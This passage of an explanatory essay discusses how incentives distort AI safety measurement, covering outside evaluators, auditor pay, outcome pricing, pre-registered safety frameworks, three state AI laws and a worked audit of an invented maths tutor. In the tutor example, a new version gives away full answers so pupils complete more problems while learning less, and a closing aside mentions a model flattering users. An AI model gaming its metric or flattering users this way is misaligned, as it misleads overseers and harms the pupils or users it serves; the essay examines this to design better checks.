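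AI developers face the same difficulty, because the worst outcomes are rare and the available metrics cover more ordinary ones. A bonus for having few reported incidents also rewards staff for not looking for incidents. A bonus for passing safety tests gives them a reason to choose easy tests, or to train the model on questions like those in the tests.

The alternative is to leave safety measures out of pay. Safety staff would get a fixed salary and a manager who has no launch target. This protects the measurements, because nobody earns more by improving them. But the engineers who build the product would still have their own targets, and they may come to see safety as another department's job.

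A company could instead reward people for finding problems, whoever caused them, and withhold bonuses from anyone who hid one. It would have to judge how serious each report is, or staff would file many trivial ones. No AI developer has published a trial of either approach, so the argument for this one is based on what tends to go wrong with the others.

### Measurement by outsiders

METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

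Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. That is better than relying on Anthropic alone, because METR doesn't sell the models. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence could support several interpretations, and other researchers can't compare those interpretations without seeing the evidence.

Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk teams. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the evaluators will monitor measures such as how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The depth of evaluators' access matters a great deal. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 forum post, argued that the British government's testers had apparently received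 only shallow access to that model. Ordinary users have more time and better methods, so they might later find dangerous abilities that the testers had missed.

Independence also depends on who pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories reduced their pollution.

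This is strong evidence that payment affects what auditors report, but those auditors were measuring emissions against a known limit. AI evaluators also have to decide what to measure, and only a few organisations have the skills to do this work. If evaluators need a company's goodwill to get access next year, paying them from a central fund won't make them fully independent.

### Who pays, and for what

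Advertising gives a developer a reason to increase use, and a flat subscription weakens that reason without removing it. Payment for results should work better, because the developer earns nothing until the assistant has done the job. In 2025 the software company Intercom charged 99 cents for each query that Fin, its customer-service assistant, resolved. It counted a query as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help.

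Suppose 100 people contact a shop that uses Fin. Fin solves 50 problems and passes 30 people on to human staff, and the other 20 people give up and leave. The shop pays $69.30 for 70 resolutions, including $19.80 for the 20 people who gave up. Like the manager who counted calls, the shop is paying for a number that can rise when a problem goes unsolved.

The shop can protect itself better than a social media user can, because it can ring some of the 20 people, check whether they bought anything again, and cancel the contract. Payment for results therefore suits tasks where the buyer can check the work, such as processing a refund or fixing a program. It suits personal advice much less well, because nobody can tell within a day whether the advice was right, and perhaps nobody ever can.

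### Promises made before the results are in

A company that decides what counts as unsafe after seeing its test results can justify almost any launch. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify dangerous capabilities in advance. For example, one might state that a model able to help someone who has basic training make a biological weapon would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards.

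Medicine offers some evidence that choosing the measure in advance helps. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) reviewed 55 large trials on heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand, only 2 did. Treatments and trial methods also changed, but this is the drop one would expect if earlier researchers had sometimes picked the outcome that looked best.

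Unlike medical researchers, AI developers usually write their own rules and can change them. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its plan for handling severe risks, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Acknowledging a change is more honest than quietly dropping a rule, but the policy lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standard.

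Unwritten promises are even weaker. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Anthropic had made no firm public commitment of this kind, so when people later accused it of breaking its word, they were arguing about what had been said in private.

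### What three state laws check

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to write down some of these promises. The main duties apply to developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
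| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

The California statute, as published by Counsel Stack, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Because of the words "comply with", a company that ignores its own published promises is breaking the law. It may remove trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

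Incident reports come closest to measuring outcomes, since they describe something that went wrong. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists what New York's reports must contain: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain-language description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. Regulators should be careful about counting these reports, because a company that reports no incidents may be safe or may not have looked for any.

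The audits in Illinois go further than anything in the California and New York laws. An earlier version of California's SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opposition, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. New York's final act also left out audits that had been in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

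An Illinois auditor will mainly check whether a developer has followed its own framework, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. A company with an ambitious plan could therefore fail while a less safe company with a modest plan passes easily, so lawyers may advise their clients to promise less. Meta's settlement with the states avoids this problem for age checks by setting the accuracy they must reach and having outsiders test them.

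So compliance with the three laws mostly depends on paperwork and procedure, which can still be useful. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's approach as starting with transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. If several companies publish their risk assessments and report their incidents, legislators could eventually see which precautions go with fewer accidents and require those precautions. The laws also focus on catastrophic risks, so a model flattering its users would probably not count as an incident.

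### An audit of an invented tutor

A company can largely check for itself whether its metrics still serve its stated value. Suppose it sells schools an AI tutor for maths homework.

| Question | Answer for the tutor |
|---|---|
| What is the stated value? | Pupils learn to solve problems on their own |
| What is the metric? | Problems each pupil completes correctly in a week |
| How could they part? | The tutor gives away answers, so pupils finish more problems and learn less |
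| What is the check? | A test that pupils take without the tutor, set and marked by an outside exam board |
| Who may act? | The head of teaching can hold a release, and only the board can overrule that, after giving schools its reasons in writing |

The company doesn't tie the head of teaching's pay to use or sales. It also decides, before seeing any results, that it can release a new version only if the test shows that scores haven't fallen by two points or more. An inconclusive test therefore counts against the release, as it would with a well-designed guardrail.

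For one term, the company gives 1,600 randomly chosen pupils the current tutor and another 1,600 a new version. Pupils with the new version complete 26 problems a week, compared with 20 for the others, but average 58% instead of 62% on the test they take without the tutor. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the true fall is probably between 2.6 and 5.4 points, so the head of teaching delays the release.

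The sales director objects that schools like the new version and want to renew. They do, but they have seen only the homework results. Staff read a random sample of conversations, with names removed, and find that the new version often gives the full answer in its first reply. They change it so that pupils must try a step before they get a hint. In the next term's trial, pupils complete 23 problems a week and, without the tutor, score 62%, the same as the comparison group. The margin of error is about 1.4 points, so the revised version passes, and it keeps part of the original gain in homework.

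The exam board writes new questions every term and doesn't show them to the product team, who could otherwise train the tutor to drill pupils on them. Once a year the company also tests a group of pupils who haven't used the tutor, in case both versions share a fault.
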